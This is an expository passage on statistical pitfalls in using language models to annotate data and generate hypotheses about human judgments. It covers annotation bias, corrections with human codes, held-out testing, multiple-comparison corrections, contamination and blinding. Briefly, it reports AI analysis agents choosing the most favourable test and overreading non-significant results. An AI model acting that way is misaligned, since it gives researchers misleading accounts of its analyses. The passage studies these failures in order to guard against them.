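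### How annotation errors bias an effect

Once a label has passed, the annotator has to mark the whole dataset with it so that the researcher can estimate how the named feature relates to people's judgments. Sengupta and colleagues compared language models with experts on features ranging from exclamation marks to metaphor, and GPT-5 had an average F1 of 0.80. They warn that annotation errors can produce false discoveries. How likely this is depends on whether the errors are related to the outcome, which an average score doesn't show.

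Consider 10,000 chatbot replies, half with a thumbs-up and half with a thumbs-down. In each half, 2,000 replies are empathetic, so empathy has no relation to the ratings. Among the thumbs-up replies, an annotator marks 90% of the empathetic ones and 20% of the others as empathetic. Among the thumbs-down replies, it marks 80% and 10%. The annotator is right 85% of the time overall, but it marks 2,400 thumbs-up replies and only 1,900 thumbs-down replies as empathetic. As a result, 56% of the marked replies have a thumbs-up, compared with 46% of the unmarked ones. The true gap is zero, but the researcher would report a gap of 10 percentage points with a p-value far below one in a trillion.

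If the annotator had instead caught 85% and wrongly marked 15% in both halves, no gap would have appeared. Errors unrelated to the outcome only shrink a real gap. With these error rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear as about 14.

Hiding the ratings from the annotator helps, but its errors can still correlate with them. If the annotator tends to mistake long replies for empathetic ones, and users like long replies, it will wrongly mark thumbs-up replies as empathetic more often than other replies. More data will not fix this, because the spurious difference stays the same size while its p-value shrinks.

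The same problem arises when a model supplies the judgments instead of the feature. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a model's ratings are slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for another. If the groups are the same size and each error is half a point, the errors average to zero overall, but the estimated difference between the groups is a full point too high.

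### Wrong conclusions in practice

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often annotation errors change a study's conclusion. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's. Labels from even the best models led to a different conclusion than the human labels for about 31% of the hypotheses, and labels from small models did so for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones.

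These figures probably overstate the problem for clear effects. Errors were most frequent, approaching 70%, when the p-value was near the usual threshold of 0.05. In those cases, a second team of human coders might well have reached a different conclusion too. Newer models should also make fewer mistakes, though the improvement may be smaller than expected, because a model's accuracy on the task accounted for only 8% of the explained variation in risk. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 1%.

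Prompt wording has small effects on average, but researchers can still abuse the choice of model and prompt. By choosing among the models and a few rephrased prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the true effects. A researcher who tries several annotators and reports the one that gives the clearest result could accidentally do the same.

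Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples*, report similar instability. They used various models and prompts to label 10,000 congressional bills by topic, then estimated how the topics related to facts about each bill's sponsor. Changing the model or prompt changed the size, significance and sometimes the sign of the estimates.

### Correcting the estimate with human codes

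The remedy is to have people code a random sample of the items and use it to estimate the annotator's bias. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a review of measurement with AI, explains that such samples can support valid conclusions even when the model's errors are arbitrarily biased. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Measurement with Validation Samples*, give formulas for several kinds of estimate. When the annotator supplies the feature, each item gets a corrected mark:

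corrected mark = ĥ + (c/π)(h − ĥ)

Here ĥ is the annotator's mark, h is the human code, c is 1 if a person coded the item and 0 otherwise, and π is the share of items that people coded. For an uncoded item, the corrected mark is ĥ. For a coded item, the formula multiplies any difference between h and ĥ by 1/π, so that it also accounts for similar errors among the uncoded items.

In the example of 10,000 replies, suppose people code a random 1,000 and the sample happens to match the whole dataset exactly:

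| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's count, all replies | 2,400 | 1,900 |
| Annotator's count, coded sample | 240 | 190 |
| Human count, coded sample | 200 | 200 |
| Correction (difference × 10) | −400 | +100 |
| Corrected count, all replies | 2,000 | 2,000 |

After the correction, half of the empathetic replies and half of the others have a thumbs-up, so the false gap of 10 points disappears. In a real sample, the two shares would rarely match exactly. The corrected gap would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 6 if the researcher used only the 1,000 human codes. The annotator's 10,000 marks add only a little precision in this case.

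A more accurate annotator would improve precision more. *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates* (Duan and Pelger, 2026) applied a correction of this kind to a study of news sentiment and stock returns. The corrected estimates gave stable conclusions, while the uncorrected estimates varied with the model and prompt. The corrected confidence interval was also about half as wide as the interval from human labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only the most likely label, can also affect precision.

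Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic. In their tests, 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they added model labels without correction. Two standard corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the uncorrected analyses understated their margins of error. With only 100 human codes in the example above, the margin would be about 20 points, and a researcher would usually miss a real gap of 10 points.

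*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts code 5% to 10% of the items, but 5% of 2,000 headlines is only 100. The number of coded items is a better guide than the percentage because, as Dell and Rambachan point out, it largely determines the precision of the corrected estimate when the coded share is small.

The correction also treats the human codes as the truth. This is reasonable if trained coders apply a clear definition, but harder to defend for a quality such as grooming, on which Ludwig and Mullainathan's raters agreed only weakly. In such cases, several people should code each item, and the result will concern their average impression.

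When several language models replace human annotators, their error rates can in principle be estimated by comparing the labels of three imperfect models. The usual method requires the models' errors to be independent among texts with the same true label. Dell and Rambachan tested this on the bills and on speeches about immigration, treating the human labels as the truth, and found that errors were strongly correlated across both prompts and models. If three models all treated length as empathy, for example, their labels would agree but be wrong. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the requirement by allowing for errors that the models share because of recorded characteristics, such as a text's length or style. That could handle the mistake about length, but not shared errors that the recorded characteristics don't capture.

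## Testing on held-out data

Some features will match people's choices by chance, even if the annotator makes no mistakes. Searching makes this worse, because a program that tries many features and keeps the ones that fit best will keep some that match by chance along with the real ones. The usual remedy is sample splitting, in which the researcher divides the records before starting, searches for hypotheses in one part, and tests them in the other.

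Suppose a company collects 100 pairs of chatbot replies, and a language model proposes 60 features that have nothing to do with what visitors prefer, such as whether a reply has an even number of words. Each feature will correctly predict 50 of the 100 choices, give or take five. But the best of the 60 will typically be right 61 or 62 times, which is about as accurate as empathy was in the invented comparison. On 100 new pairs, that feature will be right only about 50 times. With 1,000 pairs the problem is smaller, but the best of the 60 would still be right about 54% of the time.

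Selection also exaggerates real effects. A feature that ranks first among many usually does so partly by chance, so its effect tends to be smaller in new data. Researchers should therefore report effect sizes from the held-out data, not from the search.

### Correcting for many tests

Held-out data removes the advantage a feature gained from the search, but a researcher who tests many hypotheses on it can still get false positives by chance. A feature unrelated to the judgment has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. Sixty such features will produce three false positives on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

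The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 60 hypotheses, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008, which keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%. With this stricter threshold, the researcher will miss more real effects.

False discovery rate control is more lenient. It limits the share of accepted hypotheses that are false, averaged over many studies, instead of trying to avoid every false finding. In the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

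p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q

where q is the share of false findings the researcher will tolerate. The researcher then accepts the hypotheses ranked 1 to k. Suppose that six of 60 hypotheses have the p-values below, the other 54 have p-values above 0.05, and q is 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.0017 |
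| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.0029 | 0.0008 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0038 | 0.0008 | 0.0042 |
| 6 | 0.0210 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 |

Bonferroni accepts two hypotheses and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts five. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related. This more lenient method makes sense when the accepted hypotheses will go on to an experiment, since one false lead among twenty wastes little effort. Bonferroni is safer for a claim that somebody will act on directly.

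Neither method settles which tests to count together. A researcher with three datasets and 20 hypotheses for each could correct for the 20 tests within each dataset or for all 60.

### The Upworthy archive

Headline clicks are a good case for studying these problems because several teams have searched the same large archive. In *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021), Matias, Munger and colleagues published all 32,487 experiments that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. Each experiment compared several "packages", which combined a headline, an image and sometimes other text. The site randomly assigned visitors to packages about 538 million times and recorded 8.2 million clicks.

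Matias and colleagues divided the experiments at random into three parts, with each week represented in proportion:

| Part | Experiments | Packages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4,873 | 22,666 |
| Confirmatory | 22,743 | 105,551 |
| Hold-out | 4,871 | 22,600 |

(Zhou and colleagues' figure of 22,666 articles for the whole archive appears to be the number of packages in the exploratory part.)

A researcher can search the exploratory part freely and then test the results on the confirmatory part, which is more than four times as large. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues drew hypotheses from earlier research and the exploratory part, published them, and then tested them on a much larger part that became available later.

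*LOLA* (2024), which develops a method for choosing headlines, uses only 17,681 of the experiments because many of the others compared images.

A single experiment is also weak evidence about which headline was better. The average package had about 3,570 viewers, of whom 1.5% clicked. If five headlines were equally appealing, luck alone would typically give the top headline a click rate of about 1.76% and the bottom one 1.28%, a difference of over a third. There would also be a 29% chance that at least one of the ten pairs differed at p < 0.05. Editors watched the results come in and stopped an experiment when they were satisfied, which could make the gap look even larger.

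Zhou et al. and Movva et al. both paired the most-clicked headline in each experiment with the least-clicked one, so some of their labels must be due to luck. Because luck is unrelated to the headlines' features, these labels do not create false drivers, but they do make real ones harder to detect.

### An effect that changed direction

Batista and Ross (2024), in *Words That Work*, generated hypotheses from over 60,000 Upworthy headlines by combining language models, machine learning and psychology experiments. They gave the language model headlines that had done well and badly and used it to suggest what distinguished them. They then tested some of the hypotheses on data they had not used to generate them: 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts.

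Describing physical reactions significantly increased engagement, and focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour decreased it. References to multimedia, such as videos and GIFs, significantly increased engagement in one dataset and significantly decreased it in the other. Movva and colleagues later found that Upworthy headlines that emphasised video got more clicks, which suggests that the increase was in the headline dataset.

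The reversal is more informative than a failed replication would have been. Both effects were significant, so neither is likely to be due to luck. A researcher who had tested the hypothesis only on more headlines would have confirmed it and might have advised people to mention videos in their social media posts, which would probably have done harm.

The hypothesis also didn't specify whether multimedia would increase or decrease engagement, so either result could count as support. Stating the direction beforehand makes a test harder to pass, and the direction is not always obvious. Banerjee and Urminsky's *The Language That Drives Engagement* found that textual cues recommended by earlier research and industry affect how well headlines perform, but that the recommendations were sometimes wrong about whether a cue helps or hurts.

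### Forty-five hypotheses out of sixty

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches. Besides HypoGeniC, these were NLParam, which trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its features, and BERTopic, which groups texts by topic. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini marked the held-out texts for each hypothesis, and the researchers put all 20 sets of marks into one regression. The table shows how many hypotheses had a significant coefficient:

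| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

The significance threshold of 0.0025 corrects for the 20 hypotheses in each dataset. Correcting for all 60 would lower it to 0.0008, which might remove a few of the weaker results but would not change the conclusion. At 0.0025, 60 useless hypotheses would produce 0.15 findings on average, so luck cannot account for 45 findings, or even 20.

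The counts are best read as the number of distinct predictors that each method found, because in a shared regression a hypothesis gets credit only for what it adds to the others. A method that describes one real pattern in five ways may get credit for it once. The comparison therefore does not show that 17 of HypoGeniC's 20 headline hypotheses were false. The methods were also closer in predictive performance than in their counts. On headlines, HypotheSAEs had an AUC of 0.69 and HypoGeniC 0.65, and on reviews HypoGeniC predicted slightly better.

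Statistical significance also depends on the size of the held-out set. With 12,000 held-out speeches, one hypothesis, that the speaker "discusses economic growth", was significant even though Republicans' share of the speeches that fit this description was only one percentage point higher than their share of the rest.

A small held-out set, by contrast, can miss real effects. Suppose 5% of 4,400 held-out items have a feature, and people choose about half of the items overall. With a significance threshold of 0.0025, the rates at which people choose items with and without the feature would have to differ by roughly 10 percentage points. With 440 items, they would have to differ by about 33 points, and few real features make that much difference. Movva and colleagues therefore kept about 4,400 headline pairs for testing, although this left only 8,800 for the search. The smallest difference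 among their significant headline hypotheses was 9 points.

Movva and colleagues also tested the five hypotheses that Batista and Ross had found. Together, these five predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. Batista and Ross had fewer hypotheses, which explains some of the difference. But they may also have had an advantage, because their search covered almost the whole archive and could have included some of the test headlines.

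### Using up a held-out set

A held-out set gives an unbiased result only if nobody has used it to choose what to test. Each time a researcher revises a hypothesis after seeing the held-out result, the new version partly fits chance patterns in that set.

Adjusting features on held-out data can quickly produce a misleading result. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 held-out pairs and 60 features that predict choices no better than coin tosses. She checks each feature on the held-out pairs and reverses any that is wrong more often than right, so that "longer sentences win" becomes "shorter sentences win". She then predicts each choice by a majority vote of the 60 features. The vote will be right on about 58% of the same pairs, and if she calculates a p-value as if she hadn't already used them, it will be about one in a million. On new pairs, the vote will be right about half the time.

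A Bonferroni correction for 60 tests would not have helped, because the vote is a further hypothesis that she built from the results of the first 60, and she could have built an enormous number of others the same way. It is safest to try out ideas on one set of data and keep another untouched until the end, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with the 19,009 arrests they set aside.

Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took similar care when they trained models to predict Upworthy clicks. They tuned the models on a separate period within the training data and ran each final model on the test set once. They chose the strongest of five existing methods by its test-set score, so any luck in that choice favored the existing method over their own. That method picked the more-clicked headline in 86.5% of pairs, and their new method did in 87.4%. Because the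 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 2.0 points, they reported that their method had not met the standard they set in advance.

They also corrected for multiple tests within each group of related comparisons, and listed all the groups so that readers can see which comparisons they counted together. They used Holm's method, which gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never accepts fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

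### What ExperiGen's correction covers

Automated systems make it easy to run many tests without counting them all. ExperiGen's threshold of 0.0125 corrects for the four rounds in a single loop, but Sengupta and colleagues ran the system for 30 or more starting hypotheses. Correcting for all 120 rounds in 30 such loops would require a threshold of 0.05/120, or about 0.0004.

In one of their examples, from data on online arguments, replies that cited evidence or suggested that the poster draw on personal experience succeeded 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.8% for other replies. The p-value was 0.003, which would pass the first threshold but not the second. The agents then divided the posts by whether they made claims about self-discipline or social norms. Among posts that did, the success rates were 19.3% and 10.1%, with a p-value below 0.001. This may well be a real effect, but searching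 for a subgroup in which a modest effect becomes large is another way to get a strong result by chance.

The correction also leaves out choices the Experimenter makes within a round. In a study of sign-up forms on websites, the Experimenter counted a form as centred if its middle was within 8% of the page's width from the middle of the page, and a shadow as soft if its opacity was below 0.35. Other cut-offs would have given different p-values. The Experimenter's instructions require it to correct for any multiple comparisons it makes, but this relies on a language model to keep count of its own attempts.

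Testing on held-out data makes up for much of this. For their final counts, Sengupta and colleagues put the accepted hypotheses into a regression on held-out data and applied a Bonferroni correction. On headlines, 21 of ExperiGen's hypotheses passed, compared with 12 for HypotheSAEs and three for HypoGeniC. Uncounted tests during the search do not bias this result if the agents never saw the held-out data. Held-out testing does not correct the p-values from the search itself, such as the 0.003 above.

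Sengupta and colleagues also report a "false discovery rate" below 5% for ExperiGen and 20% to 25% for earlier methods. This is the share of accepted hypotheses that experts rejected on review, not the statistical quantity of the same name. Expert review is valuable because experts can recognise patterns that come from how the dataset was assembled. But they cannot tell when a plausible hypothesis fits the data by chance, and they may reject a true one because it sounds odd. For example, many would probably have rejected the hypothesis that the position of a pair of stockings on a table affects how people judge it.

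### Faults that a random split copies

A random split protects against chance findings but not against faults in the data, because it puts the same faults in both parts. One fault in the Upworthy archive went unnoticed for years. An outside researcher saw that some packages had many more or fewer viewers than others in the same experiment, which proper random assignment should rarely produce. Matias and the archive's other creators traced the imbalance to the period from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, which contains 22% of the experiments.

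They could not establish the cause, but their best guess is a fault in the site's cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache may have stored a page with one package and shown it to everybody until the copy expired, then done the same with the next, so that visitors at different times saw different packages. Suppose 2% of evening visitors click, whatever headline they see, and 1% of morning visitors do. A headline shown in the evening would then seem twice as good as an identical one shown in the morning.

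Splitting the archive into three parts does not protect against false patterns caused by the cache, because each part contains its share of experiments from every week. If the order in which the cache showed the packages had depended on their wording, for instance because editors tended to enter the boldest headline last, a false pattern could have appeared in the exploratory part and passed the test on the confirmatory part.

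This does not seem to have happened. Matias and colleagues alerted the seven teams that had published causal research using the archive, and the teams repeated their analyses without the suspect experiments. No finding changed materially. A team that had studied 24,333 pairs of headlines called the new results nearly indistinguishable from the old ones. Another team still found that negative words increased clicks and positive words reduced them. Matias points out that the suspect experiments were too few to overturn a result from more than 25,000 others. The order of the packages was also probably unrelated to their wording, in which case the fault would have added noise without favouring any feature. Later studies, including those by Movva and colleagues and by Jung and An, leave out the affected months.

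Confounders survive a random split for the same reason as faults do.

### Splitting by person, prompt and time

Records that have something in common should stay on the same side of a split, because otherwise the test data partly duplicate the search data. Ludwig and Mullainathan split their arrest records by person for this reason.

In the Upworthy data, the same headline can appear in several experiments, because editors who were unhappy with a result could start another experiment with some of the same material. Keeping all the headlines from one experiment together is therefore not enough to separate the training data from the held-out data, so Movva and colleagues made sure that no headline appeared in both.

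With chatbot replies, the prompt matters as well. Suppose 50 of 1,000 votes are on replies to the same recipe request, and the reply with numbered steps usually wins. A random split would put about 25 of these votes on each side, so "visitors prefer numbered steps" could pass the test largely because of one recipe. If all votes on a prompt were on the same side, the hypothesis would have to hold for other requests to pass. Likewise, if a few people cast most of the votes, a split by person would show whether a preference extends beyond them.

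Audiences and habits change over time. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that the people in their experiments could differ from day to day. For example, if an article about a celebrity was spreading on social media, the celebrity's fans might make up most of that day's participants. A random split puts experiments from the same day on both sides of the split, so it cannot show whether a result depends on who visited that day.

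Jung and An split the archive by date, training on experiments from before October 2014 and testing on later ones. They compared only headlines that appeared with the same image and opening paragraph, so images can't explain the difference in clicks. In the later period, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without one, with a correlation of −0.17. One of the models they trained on the earlier clicks avoided question marks to almost exactly the same degree. This agrees with the HypotheSAEs hypothesis about questions and adds evidence that the pattern held across both periods.

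Splitting the data by date can also show that a pattern depends on circumstances. For example, HypotheSAEs accepted the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign of Republican speakers, but ExperiGen rejected it. The phrase passed a test on held-out speeches, but the relationship reversed when Sengupta and colleagues tested it on an earlier Congress with a Democratic majority.

Even with the strictest split of the archive, all the data come from one publisher and its readers between 2013 and 2015. The social media posts that Batista and Ross used were a harder test than any split of the headlines could have been.

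### What the model has already read

Holding data back from a search does not help if the language model saw them in training. With a public archive, this can happen in two ways.

The model may remember the outcomes. Upworthy published only the headline its editors chose, usually a successful one, so a model could do well by favouring headlines it had seen before. Jung and An tested the language model Qwen3-8B for this before training it on clicks. They gave it the first half of each of 600 held-out headlines and asked it to continue. It completed only one exactly, and it did not recall winners more often than losers. When asked which of two headlines a reader would click, it was right 53.7% of the time, so any memory of the outcomes helped it little without further training.

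This is reassuring but incomplete, as they acknowledge. A model can recognise a headline that it can't recite, and training on clicks might make use of that memory. They did not check for memorised click counts or run the test on the larger commercial models, which may have memorised more.

The model may also have read other researchers' conclusions from the data, and no check for memorised headlines would detect this. Matias reported that dozens of researchers had used the archive by 2024. If a model has read that negative words attract clicks and proposes this as a hypothesis, testing it on the archive repeats the analysis it came from. The hypothesis may be true, but the test adds little to the existing evidence.

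Published support for a model's hypotheses can mislead in the same way. Sengupta and colleagues list ten of ExperiGen's hypotheses about headlines and cite earlier research that supports seven of them. For six of the seven, they cite a study that Movva and colleagues identify as an analysis of the Upworthy archive. ExperiGen's headline data came from the same archive, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the hypotheses. The model could also have drawn the hypotheses from studies in its training data.

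But a model may not use a result it has read. When Jung and An asked Qwen3-8B to choose as a reader would, it favoured headlines with question marks, although research on the archive had reported that questions lose clicks. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured headlines without question marks, as real readers did, but less than half as strongly.

Prompting a model for hypotheses before giving it any records gives some idea of what it would propose without them, but doesn't show whether those hypotheses came from the test data. A cleaner test uses judgments that people made after the model's training ended. A company can collect these by running new experiments on its own website. A researcher who has only a public archive from 2015 should at least look for a second source that few people have written about.

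## Blind tests, decoys and planted answers

A test on fresh data can still mislead if the people or models who carry it out know which result to expect. Medical researchers guard against this by hiding who received the drug and who received the placebo. A blind protocol for testing hypotheses about judgments hides different information from the generator, the annotator and the judge, depending on what could bias each one.

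### Annotators who cannot see the outcome

An annotator who marks which replies are empathetic should not know which replies people chose, because that knowledge can influence the doubtful cases. Suppose people's choices in 1,000 pairs have nothing to do with empathy. In 800 pairs, one reply is obviously more empathetic, and people choose it 400 times. In the other 200, the replies are about equally empathetic, and an annotator who can see the choices always marks the chosen reply as more empathetic. The researcher then finds that people chose the more empathetic reply in 600 of the 1,000 pairs, with a p-value below one in a billion. Without seeing the choices, the annotator would have marked the chosen reply in about half of the doubtful pairs, and the total would have been close to 500.

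Outcomes can also leak by accident, for example when a file always lists the winning reply first. Even if annotators can't see which reply people picked, those who read the whole hypothesis ("people prefer empathetic replies") may mark whichever reply seems better as the more empathetic one. It is safer to shuffle the replies and ask only which one is more empathetic.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, took these precautions in a study of what drives language models' behaviour. In their program, one model edits a prompt to find the cause of an odd behaviour, such as misstating what a piece of code does, and collects 30 new responses after each edit. A second model marks whether each response shows the behaviour, using the same yes-or-no question each time. In a separate step, the second model describes each edit without access to the results. If it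 had them, it might write "removed the misleading names" instead of "renamed the parameters", and anyone later asked to predict the edit's effect could guess it from the wording.

### Judges who cannot recognise a decoy

People who rate a list of hypotheses usually have nothing to compare them with. A researcher can provide a comparison by mixing in unlabelled decoys, which are hypotheses the researcher has reason to think are wrong. If people rate the decoys as highly as the other hypotheses, their ratings are not evidence of which hypotheses are right.

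Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind HypoGeniC, used a design of this kind in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*. They used the internal representations of the language model GPT-2 XL to predict brain activity that an earlier study had recorded in people reading *Harry Potter*. They then showed GPT-3 samples from the 100 sentences with the worst predictions and the 100 with the best, and asked how the two groups differed. Another model ranked the answers by how well they separated the groups in held-out sentences. High-ranking answers included claims that the badly predicted sentences were emotionally intense or grammatically complex.

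To check the ranking, the researchers collected 1,400 trials from ten participants. Each trial showed a hypothesis from either the top ten or the bottom ten, along with two sentences in random order, one of which was badly predicted. Participants chose the sentence that the hypothesis fitted better or answered "equally true". They tended to choose the badly predicted sentence for the top hypotheses and "equally true" for the bottom ones. The difference was significant (p = 0.024).

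This is modest support for the ranking. The researchers used a chi-square test, which treats observations as independent, but the trials came from only ten people and 20 hypotheses. The decoys were also easy, since most of the bottom hypotheses failed to separate the two groups at all. When they repeated the search with one person listening to stories, similar themes came up, but only one of the top ten hypotheses had a p-value below 0.05.

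The participants also judged only whether a hypothesis described a sentence, not whether it explained anyone's brain activity. One of the top hypotheses was that the sentences were "emotionally charged, making it challenging for language models to accurately interpret" their tone. A participant could agree that a sentence was emotionally charged without having any view on whether this made it hard for language models to interpret. The wording also suggests that GPT-3 was told what the two groups were, which the researchers could have withheld.

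### What expert ratings measure

Sengupta and colleagues asked five professors to review ExperiGen's hypotheses about persuasion on ChangeMyView. Each professor rated five hypotheses from a random sample of ten, which gave 25 ratings. The professors called the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel in 88% of the ratings and recommended pursuing it as a research project in 76%. The average quality score was 4.24 out of 5.

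These are good marks, but the researchers didn't ask the professors whether the hypotheses were true. The professors knew an algorithm had produced the hypotheses, and they saw the p-values and effect sizes. The researchers report no decoys, so nobody knows how a false hypothesis with an equally polished write-up would have scored. They also drew the sample from hypotheses they had already classed as novel, which makes the 88% less impressive.

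One reviewer called the subgroup result about posts on self-discipline or social norms "genuinely surprising", but searching through subgroups will produce surprising results whether or not the effects are real. Another reviewer objected that a hypothesis was intuitive and trivial, which is no reason to think it false. A more informative review would include hypotheses that had failed on held-out data, remove the statistics from all of them, and test whether the experts still preferred the ones that had passed.

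Selecting for novelty can make hypotheses less accurate. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had three language models propose claims about two machine-learning benchmarks with complete tables of results, so a program could check every claim. They then had an optimiser rewrite the models' instructions to raise a model judge's scores for novelty and quality. The scores rose for all three models on both benchmarks, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%. The new instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, and these were the kinds most often true.

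The result comes from one run of the optimiser, with a language model as the judge. But the same thing could easily happen with hypotheses about people, since many claims seem obvious because they are true.

### Accuracy and liking, measured separately

People can also judge explanations of their own choices, and researchers can then check whether the explanations they like are accurate. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ran two experiments with about 450 participants each. Participants made 20 choices, either between two actions in a moral dilemma or between two films. A program inferred their preferences on ten dimensions that a language model had named, such as emotional depth.

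In some conditions the program displayed its inferences after each choice, and participants could keep each one, remove it or change its strength. The researchers compared a model that used this feedback with one that used only the choices. They measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to, and separately asked participants which model's summary of their preferences they liked better. Positive numbers in the table mean that the model with feedback did better.

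| Choices and type of feedback | Change in held-out accuracy | Preference between summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, change strength | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 |
| Films, change strength | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

In three of the four conditions, feedback improved accuracy and participants preferred the summary based on it. The exception was films when participants could only keep or remove inferences. There, feedback did not improve accuracy (p = 0.84), but participants still clearly preferred the summary based on it and rated that model's predictions as more accurate. The largest gain in accuracy also came with the weakest preference. Asking users only which summary they preferred would have suggested that feedback improved the model in all four conditions.

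The comparison is imperfect because the researchers retuned the models before calculating accuracy, whereas participants had judged summaries produced with the original settings. Participants had also edited the inferences themselves, so a summary that reflected their edits would look right to them. That would explain why they liked it even when it predicted no better.

### Analysts who fix their tests in advance

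Preregistration means writing down and dating the hypotheses, tests and criteria for success before seeing the results, so that the analyst makes her decisions before she can know which would favour her hypothesis. For a hypothesis from a language model, she should fix its exact wording and direction, the annotator model and its prompt, the confounders she will control for, the rules for excluding data and the significance threshold. Wojtowicz and his coauthors, for example, stated beforehand that feedback would increase both accuracy and liking, so the result for films counted against one of their predictions.

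Automated analysts need the same discipline. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) observed in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* that AI agents read too much into non-significant estimates and chose the most favourable test. A researcher can prevent the second problem by giving the agent a fixed analysis to run. Other analyses are still possible, as long as the report labels their results as exploratory.

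A preregistered test can still give a wrong answer if the measure is faulty. Yang and Shi preregistered 17 stages of their study. In several of them, Claude models seemed to produce more surprising true claims after reading the results of small experiments. The researchers had measured surprise by asking a panel of other models how likely an effect was to be higher, without offering "no meaningful difference" as a separate option. When they corrected the question and rescored the claims, again with preregistered criteria, the gain disappeared.

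### Shuffled outcomes

A researcher can also test the generator on data with no real pattern to find. In a shuffled-outcome control, the researcher randomly reassigns the outcomes among the items and reruns the whole procedure. The texts and the share of each outcome stay the same, but any link between feature and judgment is now due to chance. Any hypotheses the generator still returns with confidence are false alarms. If it returns 20 confident hypotheses from the real data and 18 from the shuffled data, its confidence is very weak evidence that a hypothesis is true.

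What to count depends on the method. HypotheSAEs returns as many hypotheses as the researcher requests, so the useful number is how many pass its significance test.

Rewolinski and colleagues applied this kind of control to GPT-5.2-Codex, an agent that can analyse a dataset and answer a question about it. They used 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times as it was and 100 times after the researchers had shuffled every column. It answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied details that should not matter, such as the column names and whether they told the agent that the answer was surely yes.

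They accepted a "yes" if it passed two checks. The average answer on the real data had to be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data had to overlap by less than 0.2, where

overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the distributions of the agent's answers to real data and to noise. Their overlap is 0 if they have no answers in common and 1 if they are identical.

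Five datasets passed both checks. Five others failed both, with average answers below 50 and overlaps as high as 0.84. The remaining dataset, about schools, had an average significantly above 50 (55.8) but an overlap of 0.28. Its answers varied so much (standard deviation 19.9) that a user who ran the agent once could easily have received a 75 or a 35. The agent's stated confidence was also a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

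Shuffling every column also destroys the relationships among the features. With judgment data, it is better to shuffle only the outcomes. In the invented chatbot comparison, the empathetic reply would then still usually be the longer one. But this does not detect confounding either. The empathetic reply would win about 500 of the 1,000 shuffled pairs and 620 of the real ones, so the empathy hypothesis would pass even if length explained the difference.

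### What the model would have guessed anyway

Another baseline is to ask a generator for hypotheses before giving it any records. When ExperiGen's Generator was given only a description of the columns, ExperiGen's accuracy fell, and it produced five significant hypotheses about headlines instead of 18 and four about hotel reviews instead of 16. Hypotheses that the Generator can produce without examples may well be true, but they don't show that it learned anything from the examples.

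Karvonen and colleagues used a similar control to question an earlier paper's claim of discovery. That paper presented four cases in which a tool for reading a language model's internal states helped explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training had ended before the earlier paper appeared. They asked each model ten times per behaviour for its five best guesses at the cause. The published cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 lists and among the first three in 74.

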